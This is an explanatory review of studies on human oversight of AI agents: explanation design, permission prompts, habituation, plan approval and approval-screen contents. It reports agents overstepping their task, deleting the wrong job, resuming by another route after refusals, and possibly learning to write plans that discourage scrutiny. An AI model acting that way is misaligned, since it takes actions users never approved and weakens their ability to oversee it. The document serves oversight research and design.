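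*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested three amounts of explanation on 103 students in an online course. The students had marked each other's work, and software had adjusted the marks for lenient or harsh markers. One group saw only their final grade. Another also read a short explanation of how the software calculated it. The third group saw the grade, the explanation, their classmates' original marks and the adjustments. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, the short explanation restored trust in the system, and the additional figures reduced it again. Students who got about what they expected trusted the system equally in all three groups. The experiment measured trust, so it can't show which students understood their grade best, and some of those who saw the original marks may have had good reason to object.

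In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) measured mistakes directly. Across several experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some people saw only its prediction, while others also saw how it combined the features. People who saw the calculation for two features were better at predicting what the model would do. But seeing the calculation did not make people follow the model more when that would have helped them. It also made them worse at noticing the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, because the odd features were on the screen in every version.

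This is nearly the reverse of Mercado's result. In both experiments, people saw a sometimes badly wrong recommendation, with or without the reasons for it. The reasons helped people catch the errors in one experiment and made them harder to catch in the other.

### Why the results differ

Training probably doesn't explain the difference, because 12 of the 17 automation experiments in the 2022 review used people without expertise in the field, typically university students or members of the local community. But the participants did get practice. Each person in Mercado's experiment judged 24 plans in much the same format, whereas Kizilcec's students each read about a single grade. Users are probably more like Kizilcec's students at their first few approval requests and more like Mercado's participants by the fiftieth.

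The form of the information matters as well. *Transparent Automated Advice* attributes its participants' lower workload and faster decisions to icons and graphics, and suggests that the text in other studies gave people more to take in. The supervisors of the maze robot, whose workload rose, also had more text to read. A designer can draw a vehicle's speed and fuel as wedges of a wheel because every mission involves both. An agent that books trips one day and edits spreadsheets the next has no such fixed set of quantities, which is one reason traces are mostly prose.

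Time pressure can favour giving either more detail or less. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, asked participants to search 15 buildings as fast as possible with advice from a robot. Before each building they chose light armour, which made the search take 3 seconds, or heavy armour, which made it take 7. Meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds. Wearing heavy armour unnecessarily therefore wastes 4 seconds, while wearing light armour when there are gunmen loses 16. If studying the robot's evidence takes ten seconds, it is worth doing only when it prevents the second mistake. Similarly, a minute of the teacher's reading is worthwhile if it saves £288, but not if the agent is only choosing between two identical coaches.

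The most important difference is probably whether the detail bears on the decision. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) provides some evidence for this. It reports two online studies, each with 90 people, who had to decide whether to land a probe on Mars with advice from an AI. The AI was always right about the landing in the first study and right 60% of the time in the second. Some participants first saw information about the positions of satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, then made their own assessment before they saw the AI's. People who saw the landing information made better judgments, both before and after they learned the AI's view, and were better at working out when the AI would be wrong.

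All of this information described the situation rather than how the AI worked, so people could use it to form their own opinion. Mercado's display described the vehicles and the fog, which participants could compare with their orders. The apartment experiment instead added the model's arithmetic, which contains no clue that three bathrooms and one bedroom is an odd combination. If this explanation is right, "Flexible tickets would cost £1 over your budget" should help the teacher, but a passage on how the agent ranks ticket types shouldn't. No experiment here varied training, format, time pressure and relevance separately, so this is a judgment about which explanation fits best.

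### Putting the trade-off into a formula

Sanneman and colleagues tried to describe the trade-off between understanding and workload mathematically. They used the *information bottleneck*, a method for shortening a message while keeping the part that matters. The method looks for the short version that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

Here X is the full detail, Z is the shortened version people see, and Y is what they need to work out from it. I(Y;Z) is how much people can learn about Y from the short version, and I(X;Z) is how much of the full detail the short version contains, whether they need it or not. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The formula scores a display by its usefulness minus the effort of taking it in, and β sets how much each bit of detail lowers the score.

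Suppose the museum run involved only three such questions: whether the tickets are refundable, whether entry is at 10:30 or 11:30, and which of two coach firms the agent chose. Suppose also that the teacher cares only about refunds.

| Display | Useful bits | Total bits | Score if β = 0.2 | Score if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entry time only | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
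| Refund rule only | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| All three facts | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | −3.5 |

Under the formula, the best display for a teacher with a free afternoon and attention to spare (β = 0.2) is the refund rule on its own. For one who is supervising a playground (β = 1.5), the best display is nothing, which is bad advice when £288 is at stake. Bits measure how much a fact reduces uncertainty, and a fact about £288 can have the same number of bits as a fact about the colour of the coach. The method leaves out the stakes, so an agent's designer would have to add them separately.

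Two online experiments, each with 45 usable participants, tested whether the mathematical quantities match what people experience. In the first, every square of a five-by-five grid had a value between −1 and +1. Participants saw a simplified map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. They then ranked features of the grid by importance, chose the most valuable route across it, and filled in the NASA-TLX. Some maps grouped squares of similar value, while others were just as complex but grouped squares by something irrelevant, such as their column. The second experiment did the same with values attached to colours.

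More complex maps were weakly associated with higher workload. The correlation was 0.53 for a grid with random values and between 0.18 and 0.24 in the other three tests, none of which was significant by itself. The correlation became significant in each experiment when the researchers pooled the results and allowed for differences between participants. The link between accuracy and understanding was stronger. The less accurately a map reflected the true values, the worse people ranked the features, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for the two grids and −0.47 and −0.40 for the colours. Irrelevant maps were as complex as useful ones but left people understanding less.

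In the colour experiment, better maps did not reliably help people choose a route. The researchers suggest this was partly because the map was separate from the grid where people chose, so they had to transfer information from one to the other. The nuclear operators with separate displays may have had the same difficulty.

The method suggests that a designer decide how much workload is acceptable, find the corresponding level of complexity, and then make the display as informative as possible at that level. The last step requires knowing what the reader needs. Sanneman and colleagues could supply the true values of the squares, but an agent's software has no equivalent list of what matters to its user. If the software had contained the information that the teacher cared about refunds, the agent could have asked about the extra pound in the first place.

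### Applying the results to language-model agents

All but the most recent of these experiments predate agents built on large language models. They used much simpler systems, which typically offered a few plans or warnings in a format the researchers had designed in advance. According to Bhaskara, the supporting information in Mercado's experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A language model writes its own reasons, which may also contain mistakes.

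In both Mercado's experiment and the 2026 exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more right answers when they saw reasons, but only Mercado's participants also rejected more wrong ones. Palod's participants couldn't check the answers themselves, and they read a model's full working, while Mercado's saw a few short lines and a graphic. Either difference could explain the result. *PaperTrail*, also from 2026, found lower trust. Chen and colleagues would have counted that as a success if people had then made better decisions, but there is no sign that they did.

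Modern agents also make it harder for people to stay alert. Mercado's agent was wrong in three of eight missions, so participants had good reason to read its messages. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a long-standing problem in automation: as a system becomes more reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice when something needs attention. A user whose agent has booked 40 trips without trouble will probably read the next message less carefully than anyone did in these experiments, so the benefits measured in them are best treated as an upper limit.

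Many users ask for details on demand, which would let designers avoid choosing an amount. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) reports two experiments on a version of this idea, in which people could decide when to see more detail. People with this choice used the automation no more accurately than people who always saw little or always saw a lot, although the researchers had expected them to think harder about information they had chosen to open. The first experiment is weak evidence, because the amount of detail made no difference there even when it was fixed. In the second, more detail helped. Having the choice raised trust compared with always seeing little, but it still didn't reliably improve accuracy. If the same is true of agents, a button that opens the full trace won't make up for a default view that leaves out the refund rule.

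## Choosing which actions need the user's approval first

An approval request is hard to ignore, even for a teacher who never opens the trace, but each one interrupts the teacher and delays the agent. The Apple participants wanted to confirm costly or irreversible steps. Most of an agent's tool calls are neither, so a designer has to decide which ones should require approval.

### Four policies for asking

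An agent can ask before every tool call, ask once about its plan, ask about some actions only, or never ask:

| Policy | What the user sees beforehand | Stops in the school trip | Stops in a run of 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every call | The tool and arguments of each call | 7 | 200 |
| Approve the plan | A list of intended steps | 1 | 1 |
| Approve some actions | Only the actions that a rule picks out | 1 or 2 | 10, if one call in 20 qualifies |
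| Approve nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) timed people supervising a simulated agent. Those who had to approve each of its 18 actions spent 142 seconds doing so, or about 8 seconds per request. At that rate, 200 requests would take 26 minutes. The agent would also have to wait whenever the user was away.

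### Habituation to permission prompts

*Habituation* means paying less attention to a message because it has appeared many times. It is a natural response, since after fifty harmless requests the next one is probably harmless too. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that after a while the programmer "stopped caring".

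Anthropic's August 2026 post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

The company therefore ran an experiment in which there was a right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check that can replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so they added almost nothing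 to it, bringing the combined total to 943.

Testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation is the obvious explanation for the decline, but it doesn't so easily explain why five in six testers missed the command even near the start. They may already have been habituated by earlier work, found the prompts hard to understand, or not cared what happened to a test environment. These figures suggest that people would still miss most dangerous commands if they saw fewer prompts per session and nothing else changed.

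### How far to trust the tester experiment

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people with their own files at risk might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to swap the prompt, so some of the decline could reflect who reaches 50 prompts, since people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, in the format that Claude Code uses for programmers. A teacher might do better with a question in everyday language, such as "Pay £288, no refunds?"

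The 89% alone can't show whether the check works well, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that a previous version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though 52 is a small sample.

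Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It published the tester experiment to justify making the automatic check the default on several of its paid plans, and an agent that can run for hours without stopping is a more valuable product. According to the August post, business customers who use the check produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Modest flaws in the study seem unlikely to explain a gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the direction of the gap is more certain than its exact size. Even Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

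The company's evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Asking about everything, the first policy in the table, may also lead many users to turn the requests off, which puts them on the last policy. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some of these users had accepted the risk because they would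 otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

### What people catch in a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of single requests. A plan contains many steps to disagree with, so the higher rate doesn't mean that users examine plans thirteen times as carefully. If they refused each request independently 3% of the time, 39% of runs with 16 requests would include at least one refusal. Users may also reject a plan as a convenient way to ask for changes. The 39% rate is some evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure whether they reject the right ones.

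He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant that did six everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before it started. Some could approve or correct each action during the run. Others could do both, or neither. The table gives the share of correct results for three of the tasks and the average for all six:

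| Task | No involvement | Edit the plan | Approve each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set and change alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages combine three different situations. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them unless someone split the step. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and people who edited it sometimes broke it. In the trip task, the plan was also correct, but during the run the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could correct that only if they were involved at that point.

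Participants were poor at spotting bad plans. In the three tasks with flawed plans, between 79% and 97% of those who couldn't edit the plan said they trusted it to give a correct outcome. Being able to edit plans didn't make people better at judging them, and it raised their ratings for mental demand, time pressure and frustration on the NASA-TLX. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model now, so current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes. The difference between the currency task and the trip should still matter, because a plan can't show a choice the agent hasn't discovered yet.

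Buying the museum tickets involves a choice of this kind. The plan includes the step "buy tickets", and the agent learns about the two fares only when it checks the prices. A teacher who approves the plan has agreed to a purchase without knowing which fare the agent will choose.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies had a smaller advantage in helping people stop such an action once it was visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised a risky moment as one that needed their judgment. Plans therefore seem good at preventing problems, but designers still need a way to alert users to those that arise later.

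Plans also change, so a user who approves an agent's early task list is approving a rough outline of work that the agent will plan in detail later. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied records of 5,851 real coding sessions. In 535 of them, the agent wrote a formal task list and also described its plans in prose. The two overlapped only weakly, scoring 0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The task list typically comes early and follows the user's request, while the prose comes later, after the agent has read the code.

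### Letting rules or a model decide when to ask

An agent that asks for approval of only some actions needs a way to select them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to the user for approval. The user can write the rules for sorting actions, or a model can judge each action as it comes up.

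Yan compared both methods with asking the user to approve every action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The agent asked one group about every action. It asked another group about ten actions that a model had chosen, including all seven that went beyond the task. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

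| Who decides when to ask | Requests per person | Share of the seven actions blocked | Time spent, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ask every time) | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The users' rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Yan's data can't explain why they approved more than the other groups did. Some approvals were probably sensible, since the task defined what counted as going too far and a participant may have wanted an extra phone call to the airport. It is harder to defend the approvals of actions that people had earlier said the assistant should never take. When asked, they approved 24 of 56 such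 unnecessary actions. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

The first two rows give designers little reason to hope that people will pay more attention when there are fewer requests. Seven of the requests were worth refusing, and people who answered ten requests in total blocked no more of those seven than people who answered 18. However, the session lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to tire people, and put no real money or data at risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a short list doesn't automatically make people careful than that a long list is harmless.

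### How software practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers are hard to reconcile with a 13.6% success rate in Anthropic's experiment, even allowing for the different samples. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers checking an agent's work, distinguishes *perceived* oversight, which is how carefully people think they checked, from *effective* oversight, which is whether they found and dealt with the fault. The survey measured perceived oversight and the experiment measured effective oversight.

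The survey is more useful for showing which requests people check carefully. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read permission than other permissions, and 81% were more willing when the request had clear limits. Around two-thirds were less willing to approve an action that didn't fit the task. Many would never allow access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative control of the machine (56.1%).

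Interviewees also cared about whether they could undo the action. One was wary of deletions but relied on backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that approval requests show whether the user can reverse the action. They also warn against software that learns from past approvals, because someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may have been tired or late for a deadline. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

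### A sorting rule based on stakes, reversibility and ambiguity

These practitioners were weighing, informally, how much an action could cost, whether they could undo it, and whether it was what they had asked for. A rough formula combines the three:

value of asking = chance the user would object × loss they couldn't undo × chance they notice the problem

Ambiguous instructions raise the chance that the user would object. The loss depends on the stakes and whether the action can be undone. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that something about the ticket purchase is not what the teacher wants, and that a mistake would cost the full £288. If the teacher has a 17% chance of noticing the mistake, like the testers early in a session, asking is worth 0.05 × £288 × 0.17, or £2.45. Eight seconds of the teacher's time at £20 an hour costs about 4p, so the agent should ask.

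After 50 trivial requests, the chance of noticing might be 5%, as it was for the testers. Asking about the tickets is then worth only 72p. The trivial requests took eight seconds each, and together they removed £1.73 of the protection that this request should have given. The percentages come from programmers reading commands, so the amounts are only illustrative, but they show why asking "just in case" can do harm even when each request takes only a moment.

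The same reasoning leads to a simple rule:

- If the user can easily undo the action, go ahead and report it afterwards. Mention any guess the agent made.
- If the user can't undo it and the stakes are high, ask, even if the instructions seem clear.
- If the user can't undo it but the stakes are low, ask only if the instructions left open something the user is likely to care about.
- If the action has nothing to do with the task, don't do it.

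*High stakes* has to include more than money, because a message to the wrong parent can do lasting damage even though it costs nothing to send. Most practitioners would not give an agent access to their email. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a similar rule, asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task.

Here is the rule applied to the seven steps of the school trip:

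| Step | Stakes | Can the teacher undo it? | Left open by the instructions | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check opening times and prices | None | Nothing to undo | Nothing | No |
| Compare tickets | None | Nothing to undo | Whether refunds matter | Not yet |
| Get coach quotes | Low: firms learn the date and group size | No | Little | No |
| Buy museum tickets | £288 | No | Which fare to buy | Yes |
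| Reserve the coach | £395 | Depends on the firm's terms | Which firm to use, and where it will park | Yes, unless cancelling is free |
| Draft the letter | Low | Yes | Wording | No |
| Save the files | Low | Yes, unless they replace other files | Where to put them | No |

If the agent asks separately about the tickets and the coach, the teacher might approve the tickets and then find out that the coach can't park at the museum. It would be better to ask about both at once, after getting the quotes and before paying for anything, so that the run stops once and the teacher can still change everything. Sending the letter to parents would also need approval, but the teacher asked only for a draft.

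The rule depends on the agent having the right facts. If it hasn't read the fare conditions, it should treat the purchase as irreversible, because the ticket may be non-refundable. Software that sorts actions only by which tool they use will treat refundable and non-refundable tickets alike. Yan built a sorter that worked from tools' names and descriptions, and in a simulation it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

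Ambiguity can be just as hard for an agent to notice. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the computing job with the closest matching name. The agent assumed it knew which job the user meant, so a rule that relied on it to report its doubts would not have led it to ask for approval.

Finally, when users refuse a request, they should be able to rule out either that one action or the whole approach. If the teacher refuses the standard tickets, the agent might still look for the same tickets on another website. One practitioner who spoke to Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits.

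### The objection that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that current designs can rely on the user's judgment at all. They argue that supervising an agent takes attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and skill at the task itself, but that "oversight degrades the overseer". Repeated approvals wear out people's attention, and long, fast traces make the work hard to follow. People also get less practice at the task as they hand over more of it. The argument develops what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

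They add that training could make the problem worse. Companies often train models on human feedback, and a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed plan more readily than an awkward one. If developers count those approvals as success, agents could learn to write plans that discourage scrutiny.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's testers support the point about attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers, on whether people notice less because they rely on shortcuts. Some of the developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The evidence that people lose skills comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and may not apply to someone who answers a few approval requests a week. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell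 and colleagues present it as a possibility and give no example of it happening.

One reply is that designers should make agents ask for approval less often and choose more carefully which actions need it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending people too many actions can make an agent less safe. Suppose two of an agent's 200 tool calls are mistakes. If the agent asks about all 200, one request in 100 should be refused. If it asks about only ten, including both mistakes, one in five should be refused. A user willing to spend 26 minutes reviewing all 200 could instead spend more than two and a half minutes on each of the ten.

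Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. Their proposals include letting the agent act without asking within set limits, grouping related actions into one review, and requiring explicit confirmation before consequential steps. But they think better tools are not enough, because someone out of practice won't recognise a bad choice however clearly the agent presents it. They also want people to do the task without AI from time to time, take breaks, and be tested with planted errors to check that they are still paying attention. Passi and Singh likewise argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that agents require more than a human in the loop. Breaks and planted errors suit a company whose staff supervise agents all day. A teacher who books two trips a year is more likely to forget what a standard fare means than to tire of approving one, so the approval request may have to explain the term.

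The reply is convincing about fatigue, but there is still little evidence that fewer requests lead to better decisions. Yan found no such benefit in a short session, and even the less tired of Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The content of each request may matter at least as much as the number of requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests this by giving every participant 12 decisions and varying what each request shows.

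## Choosing what an approval request should contain

An agent is reconciling supplier invoices, and its user has told it that the outside auditor should get "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to withhold, and nothing in the request shows this. To refuse the request for the right reason, the user has to connect the file with an earlier step and with the original instruction. This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, in which Hossain and colleagues tested how much of that connection a request should show the user.

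### Four screens for the same decisions

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked them to review an agent's requests. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were benign and half were unsafe, meaning that they went against the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some took the agent as many as 12 steps. Each participant used one of four screens throughout, with 20 people per screen:

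- The bare prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second screen added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps in time order.
- The fourth contained the same facts as the third, reorganised. It quoted the instruction at the top and put a statement of the action's combined effect just above the buttons.

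For the invoices, the fourth screen showed participants that "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. It also highlighted the two supporting log entries, which participants could open. It left out whether the action broke the instruction, because the third screen didn't include that fact.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time per decision | NASA-TLX |
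|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Arguments, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

### What more facts achieved

Between the first screen and the third, unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points and benign approvals by only 4.2, so people were getting better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones. Their accuracy on comprehension questions also rose, from 57.1% to 76.7%.

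The exact arguments account for about half of the fall in unsafe approvals and a third of the extra time. The other half of the fall came with the instruction and the log, but the third screen added them together, so their separate effects are unknown. An instruction such as "summary totals only" takes a second to read, while a log can have a dozen entries. If the instruction accounted for most of their combined effect, a request could leave out the log and still prevent nearly as many unsafe approvals.

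Yan's simulated day of email and travel gives some reason to think the instruction matters. All the requests used everyday language and gave the recipient or amount. One asked to book a $35 ride to the airport, which was part of the task, and another to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, which wasn't. The two requests read almost identically, and only the original task distinguishes them. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 11 approved the lounge pass and 12 approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had asked for. Some may have thought these were good ideas. The group approved 40.3% of all actions that went beyond the task, close to the 43.3% for Hossain's second screen. The tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but even with plain wording, people still approved many actions outside the task.

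Hossain's volunteers were also judging requests on someone else's behalf, and the first two screens didn't show them that person's instruction. A real user wrote the instruction and may remember it. Repeating it probably helps a teacher less if they gave the agent its task two minutes ago than if they gave it before lunch.

The extra facts made the work more demanding, raising the NASA-TLX score from 27.3 to 44.3. Such an increase was rare in the automation experiments, perhaps because few of them gave people a long log of mostly irrelevant entries.

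### What organising the same facts achieved

Comparing the last two screens is the fairest test of layout, because the log also contained enough information to work out the combined effect. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the organised screen and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for task, workflow length and decision order, the researchers estimate that the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. However, the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be zero or slightly harmful. The difference in benign approvals (103 against 105) could also easily be due to chance.

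The time saved is a little more certain. People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the organised screen (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). Their workload was about the same as with the log, which suggests that the statement saved them some searching but they still had to read the evidence.

The organised screen did no better on the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement leaves out too much in such cases. Suppose the teacher has told the agent not to share medical details with the museum. The agent copies allergies from the class register into a trip list, uses the list to fill in a lunch order, and attaches the order to the booking. "The attachment was built from the trip list" would be true but unhelpful. The request would have to trace the allergies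 from the register, through the trip list and lunch order, to the museum.

Despite these uncertainties, a designer who has already decided to show the facts has good reason to organise them. The organised screen was probably faster to use, and nothing in the results suggests it was much worse in any other way. The larger question is whether to show so many facts at all.

### What it costs to prevent one mistake

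Going from the bare prompt to the full log adds 22.3 seconds to every request, including the harmless ones. It prevents mistakes only on unsafe requests, and only on 22.5% of those. The extra time for each unsafe approval prevented is therefore

22.3 seconds ÷ (0.225 × share of requests that are unsafe) = about 99 seconds ÷ share of requests that are unsafe

The fuller screen also led people to refuse another 5 of every 120 benign requests, and those refusals add up when nearly all requests are benign:

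| Share of requests that are unsafe | Requests reviewed per unsafe approval prevented | Extra time | Extra benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 9 | 3.3 minutes | 0.2 |
| 1% | 444 | 2.75 hours | 18 |
| 0.1% | 4,444 | 27.5 hours | 185 |

If each wrong refusal takes two minutes to sort out, wrong refusals add 37 minutes to the 2.75 hours and about 6 hours to the 27.5 hours.

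Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the mistake would cost. At £20 an hour, 2.75 hours of the teacher's time costs £55, which is reasonable for avoiding a £288 loss. If only 0.1% of requests are unsafe, the reading alone costs £550 for each loss avoided, so the teacher would do better to accept the occasional loss. Reading the full log breaks even when about one request in 520 is unsafe, or a somewhat higher share if wrong refusals count too. For a mistake that costs £5, the full log would pay for itself only if at least one request in nine were unsafe.

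The same calculation shows which additions take the least time for the protection they give. At a share of 1%, adding the exact arguments to the bare prompt takes 1.7 hours per unsafe approval prevented. Then adding the instruction and the log takes 3.9 hours for each further unsafe approval prevented. Going from the bare prompt directly to the organised screen takes 1.5 hours per unsafe approval prevented, if the screen's advantage over the log is real.

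The designer decides which actions need approval, and so can change the share of requests that are unsafe. If the agent that makes two mistakes in 200 tool calls asks about only ten of those calls, including both mistakes, the time users spend reading the full log falls from 2.75 hours to about 8 minutes. A detailed request makes sense only after the agent has stopped asking about trivial actions.

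### Why the hours are only a rough guide

The times are medians, but total reading time depends on the mean. A few people who spend three minutes on a request would raise the mean without changing the median. The medians also combine equal numbers of benign and unsafe requests. When only 1% of requests are unsafe, people spend nearly all of their reading time on benign ones, and the experiment doesn't report times for those separately.

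The sample was also small. If the decisions were all independent, the fall of 22.5 points could plausibly be anything from 10 to 35, which would put the time required at a 1% share between 1.8 and 6 hours. The real range is wider, because each participant made 12 of the decisions and so they weren't fully independent.

The 50% share is the most serious problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a scanned bag or a tumour in a medical image. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that there was nothing there, but their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't reliably change. In some of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, making targets rarer raised the share missed from 10%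 to between 30% and 40%. People checking emails for attacks also miss more of them when attacks are rare.

Reading a request isn't the same as searching an image, so these figures can't simply be added to Hossain's. Few of the studies went below 1%, and reported effects tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the average may be too high. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Agent users don't usually get this feedback, although approving something and seeing no trouble afterwards may have a similar effect.

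If rarity has the same effect here, people would approve more of the unsafe requests on every screen and refuse fewer of the benign ones, so the 185 wrong refusals are probably an overestimate. The effect on the gap between the screens is harder to predict. Habituation might lead people to stop reading the log, and it would then take little time and prevent few mistakes.

Finally, the volunteers had nothing at stake and had set aside 20 minutes for the task. People spending their own money might read more carefully, and people in a hurry less carefully. The calculation is most useful for comparing designs and seeing how much the answer depends on the share of unsafe requests. A company can't use it to predict how many hours its own users would spend.

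### The contents that earned their place

Hossain and colleagues built the organised screen around four contents, which have uneven support.

The evidence is clearest for including the exact action, since that was all the second screen added. The details should come from the software's record of the call, because an agent's paraphrase may leave something out. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had approved an action and then watched the agent do something other than what they expected. The approval should apply only to the details the user saw. If the museum raises its price from £288 to £310 while the teacher is deciding, the agent needs to ask again.

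Including the user's own restriction in the request probably helped, though the experiment can't separate its effect from the log's. The request should quote the restriction, because an agent that has misunderstood "summary totals only" will misstate it when paraphrasing it, and the request will then look consistent with the instruction.

The combined effect is a statement of what will be true after the action, given everything the agent has already done. The links to evidence let the user check that statement. The experiment tested the statement and links together, and they may account for the organised screen's uncertain advantage. The links matter most when the statement is wrong, which never happened in the experiment. Someone who reads only a confident, incorrect statement could do worse than someone who reads a plain log, and Hossain and colleagues suggest testing that.

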